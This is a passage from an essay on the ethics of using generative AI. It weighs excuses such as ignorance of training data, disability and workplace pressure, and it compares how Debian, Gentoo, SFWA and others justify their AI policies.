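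*AI Workslop* (de Fine Licht, 2026) is about AI-generated work that looks adequate but isn't. De Fine Licht thinks that producing it is often wrong without being blameworthy, and he divides the excuses into those that concern control and those that concern knowledge. Deadlines and orders from above leave a worker little choice, while misleading instructions or reasonable ignorance may keep her from seeing the harm she does. Excuses concerning training data can be divided in the same way.

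Ignorance is often reasonable because developers disclose so little. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) points out that developers assembled the data for many commercially important models before any rules on transparency or opting out existed. The European Union's obligations for general-purpose models began in August 2025 but don't apply to earlier models until August 2027.

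The strength of this excuse depends on the objection. Few users could find out whether a developer bought its books, so the excuse is stronger against the complaint about piracy than the one about consent. Anyone who has followed the lawsuits can assume that a leading developer didn't ask most authors, unless it claims otherwise. Even if developers disclosed their training data, users might learn nothing about stored copies. The same paper notes that proposed American and British measures would reveal which works a developer used, but not how the model retains them.

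The woman with the laptop can't easily defend her use by saying she had no alternative, because she could ask a friend to read her essay. Hong Minhee, the Korean programmer who wanted to reclaim language models from their owners, can make that defence more convincingly. Hong argues that a language model can look like a machine for cutting readers off from authors if you read English fluently, but that other people may need one to understand an author's argument at all. Nobody would have hired a translator to put one critic's blog post into Korean for one reader, so Hong's use didn't take work from anyone.

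Disability can be an equally good reason. A blind person who uses a model to describe photographs may have no one to ask, or may not want to ask someone many times a day. But disabled people don't all see AI this way. Lamb, Brown and Grossman analysed answers from queer and disabled fiction writers, who mostly wanted nothing to do with it. A need also justifies only the use that meets it, so needing descriptions of photographs wouldn't justify generating a hundred stories for sale.

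Bowman's strict rule, that a benefit never excuses avoidable harm, seems to allow no exception for needs like these. This is less of a problem for Bowman, who doubts that most individual uses cause harm. But someone who accepts the rule and thinks they do cause harm would have to tell the blind user to stop, which is a good reason to doubt the rule.

Pressure at work is probably the most common excuse for using AI. Osmonbekov (2026), in *As bosses push workers to use AI*, cites a Gallup poll in which 52% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 21% in 2023. Many of them presumably wanted to, but people in a survey led by King's College London complained that they couldn't opt out at work (The Star, *US survey shows workers lukewarm about AI without clear rules*, 2026).

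De Fine Licht argues that managers usually bear more responsibility than workers because they set the workloads, the deadlines and the rules about AI. He borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame can land on whoever is most visible. An illustrator who discovers an AI picture in a brochure will probably complain about the designer whose name is on it, because the executive who bought the software and cut the design budget is harder to find.

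A few workers have managed to refuse to use AI. David Durman edits grant applications at the University of Kentucky, which had encouraged staff to use AI but did not require it. In September 2026 the university excused him from personally using it because of his humanist beliefs. *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he may still have to attend meetings that involve AI and work with colleagues who use it.

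Durman objected mainly to people handing over their thinking to generative AI, but he accepts autocorrect. A model trained entirely on licensed books wouldn't have satisfied him. His exemption probably cost Microsoft nothing, since the company says the whole campus has its AI tools. The same exemption would do little for a colleague who objected to Microsoft's profits.

A novelist with a day job at the university might not get the exemption either. American law protects sincere religious beliefs and comparable moral ones, but Osmonbekov notes that it doesn't protect personal preferences or political and economic views. She would have to present her complaint about unlicensed training as a moral conviction, not a grievance about lost income. The law is a poor guide to who deserves an excuse here, because a worker who fears losing her job is under the same pressure whatever her reasons for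 objecting.

### What institutional rules are aimed at

Institutions that restrict AI usually give several reasons at once, so what they ban and exempt is often better evidence of whether they object to the model, its training data or the company behind it. However, an institution may exempt something only because it can't control it.

Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) records an August vote in which the project's developers ranked eight proposals and the option of rejecting them all. The four proposals in the table show how much their targets differed.

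| Proposal | Preferred it to rejecting all | Preferred rejecting all | Probable target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban contributions written with AI | 144 | 257 | Several, including scraping and poor quality |
| Keep AI output out, but allow AI for research and criticism | 213 | 192 | The output |
| Avoid AI because of the climate | 225 | 176 | The companies and their use of energy |
| Responsible use (the winner) | 281 | 126 | Careless contributors |

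Supporters of the ban complained that AI companies had scraped Debian's websites so heavily that parts of them became unreachable. They admitted that one person's session with a model does little damage, but argued that people can use models only because of what the companies did. This is an objection to benefiting from a past wrong. Yet the ban would have covered a model trained on permitted text and exempted software that other projects had written with ChatGPT. The supporters' other reasons, such as the burden on volunteers who review contributions, fit the ban better than the complaint about scraping.

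The climate proposal's supporters objected to who was promoting the technology, how they trained it and what it consumed, rather than to the technology itself. This is close to the view that the companies are at fault. But they supported asking people to avoid language models in general, with no exception for a small one run on a laptop.

Debian's winning text neither endorses nor prohibits AI. Under it, contributors are responsible for whatever they submit, should consider where the material came from, and must not send confidential information to outside AI services without permission. The text contains no objection to training on people's works. Debian's developers didn't make such training a reason to reject contributions, though they may well disapprove of it.

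An earlier proposal, since withdrawn, would have treated the Llama and Comma models differently. Under Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), a model wouldn't have counted as free software unless its developer had also released the training data. The rule was meant to ensure that users could study and rebuild the model, and it didn't address authors' consent.

Gentoo, another volunteer-run operating system, has a much stricter rule. Its council voted unanimously to forbid any contribution created with the help of AI language tools (Górny, 2024, *AI policy approved*). The council can revisit the rule for a tool that raises no copyright, ethical or quality concerns. In the message proposing the ban, Górny complained about copyright violations, wasted energy, layoffs and "plausibly looking bullshit".

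Gentoo's exception suggests that the council objected to the tools that existed at the time, not to every possible AI. The exception would be hard to satisfy, though, since even Comma might meet the copyright concern but probably not the one about quality. Gentoo also accepts software that other projects wrote with AI, but Górny explained that Gentoo couldn't do much about it, so that exemption is weak evidence of what he thought was wrong.

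Gentoo seems to object to at least one company as well. heise online's *Too much Copilot* reports that Gentoo has begun moving from GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, to Codeberg, a German alternative, and gave GitHub's AI assistant as the reason.

In December 2025 the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) announced rules for its Nebula Awards that excluded only works written wholly by a language model. SFWA's *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle* (2025) explained that authors would disclose any other use and voters could decide for themselves. Members were outraged, according to Jane Friedman's *Nebula Awards Prohibit LLM Use at Any Point During the Writing Process*. Later the same day, the board disqualified any work whose author had used a language model at any point in writing it (Ristau, *AMENDED RULES for the Nebula Awards (NEW!)*, 2025).

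February 2026 guidance in SFWA's *Advocacy Corner* allows spellcheck, rule-based editing software and accessibility tools, provided they don't draft or transform the text. The rule as written would disqualify a novelist who checked her book the way Doctorow checks his essays, because her method, though a kind of spellcheck, uses a language model during the writing process. It would also disqualify a dyslexic writer whose accessibility tool rephrases sentences.

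The awards rule would still apply if the model were Comma, or if she had somehow trained it only on her own novels. The rule is meant to protect human authorship, which is not one of the four targets. That is a sensible aim for a literary prize, and it doesn't imply that the model was built on theft, just as a chess tournament's ban on computers doesn't.

The editor of the philosophy journal *Ethics* has floated guidelines that would stop reviewers from uploading manuscripts to services like ChatGPT, on the grounds that the services keep the files and train on them, according to Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*. This objection is to how a provider treats confidential text, so a model running offline would avoid it. But the editor also thinks reviewers should reach their own judgments, and that objection applies equally to an offline model.

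None of the current rules at Debian, Gentoo or the Nebula Awards treats a model differently if authors agreed to its training. The people who wrote the rules may still care about authors. Editors and prize committees can judge a manuscript far more easily than they can investigate a model's training data, so they may have written rules they could apply.

Universities can add to the confusion through the words they use. De Fine Licht recommended in 2025 that they offer students "licensed tools" instead of restricting AI, presumably meaning tools that a university has a contract to use. A contract with Microsoft, for example, lets a university use the company's tools, but it doesn't mean that any author licensed a book for training them.

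### Objections that don't match their exceptions

The most familiar inconsistency is complaining about stolen books and then recommending a chatbot. Someone who recommends Claude could reply that Anthropic has at least paid for many of the books it pirated. That is a fair reply if her complaint was piracy, but it doesn't help if she thinks developers should have asked permission.

Someone who objects to how particular companies behave can consistently favour one AI company over another. Singularity Weblog's *Why I Cancelled ChatGPT and Switched to Claude* objects to OpenAI's pursuit of money, political power and Pentagon contracts, and argues that every dollar paid to the company funds that pursuit. The QuitGPT boycott recommended some of OpenAI's rivals but strongly advised against Grok, according to Euronews' *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal* (2026).

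Some people who object to unlicensed training exempt "open" models. However, *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) points out that investigations have found copyrighted works in the training data of both open-weight and closed models.

A less obvious version exempts a task instead of a product. One answer in an SFWA survey, which had 1,930 responses by February 2026, distinguishes generative AI from the language models in spelling, grammar and translation software, leaving aside history and the environment. Many writers would probably accept that distinction. But if training on novels without permission is theft, a grammar checker built on such a model relies on the same theft as a chatbot that writes stories. A writer who rejects the chatbot but keeps the grammar checker is therefore objecting more to machines that write than to how they were trained.

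Users' defences can also address the wrong objection. "Nothing leaves my laptop" is a good answer to someone worried about a company's power, but it doesn't answer Bartz's objection to the training data. Another common defence is that everybody is complicit in something. Supporters of Debian's climate proposal had often heard this, and replied that the damage other people do is a reason to do less oneself. They were right that this defence is poor, although everybody's complicity may be a good reason to be gentle with people who use chatbots.

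Rules can have the same mismatch. *Codeberg Divides* criticises Codeberg, the site to which Gentoo is moving, for banning projects that consist mostly of AI-written code. The author can no longer say how much of a recent project is machine-written, and suggests that Codeberg should ban language models outright or, if its real concern is spam and overloaded servers, write rules about those.
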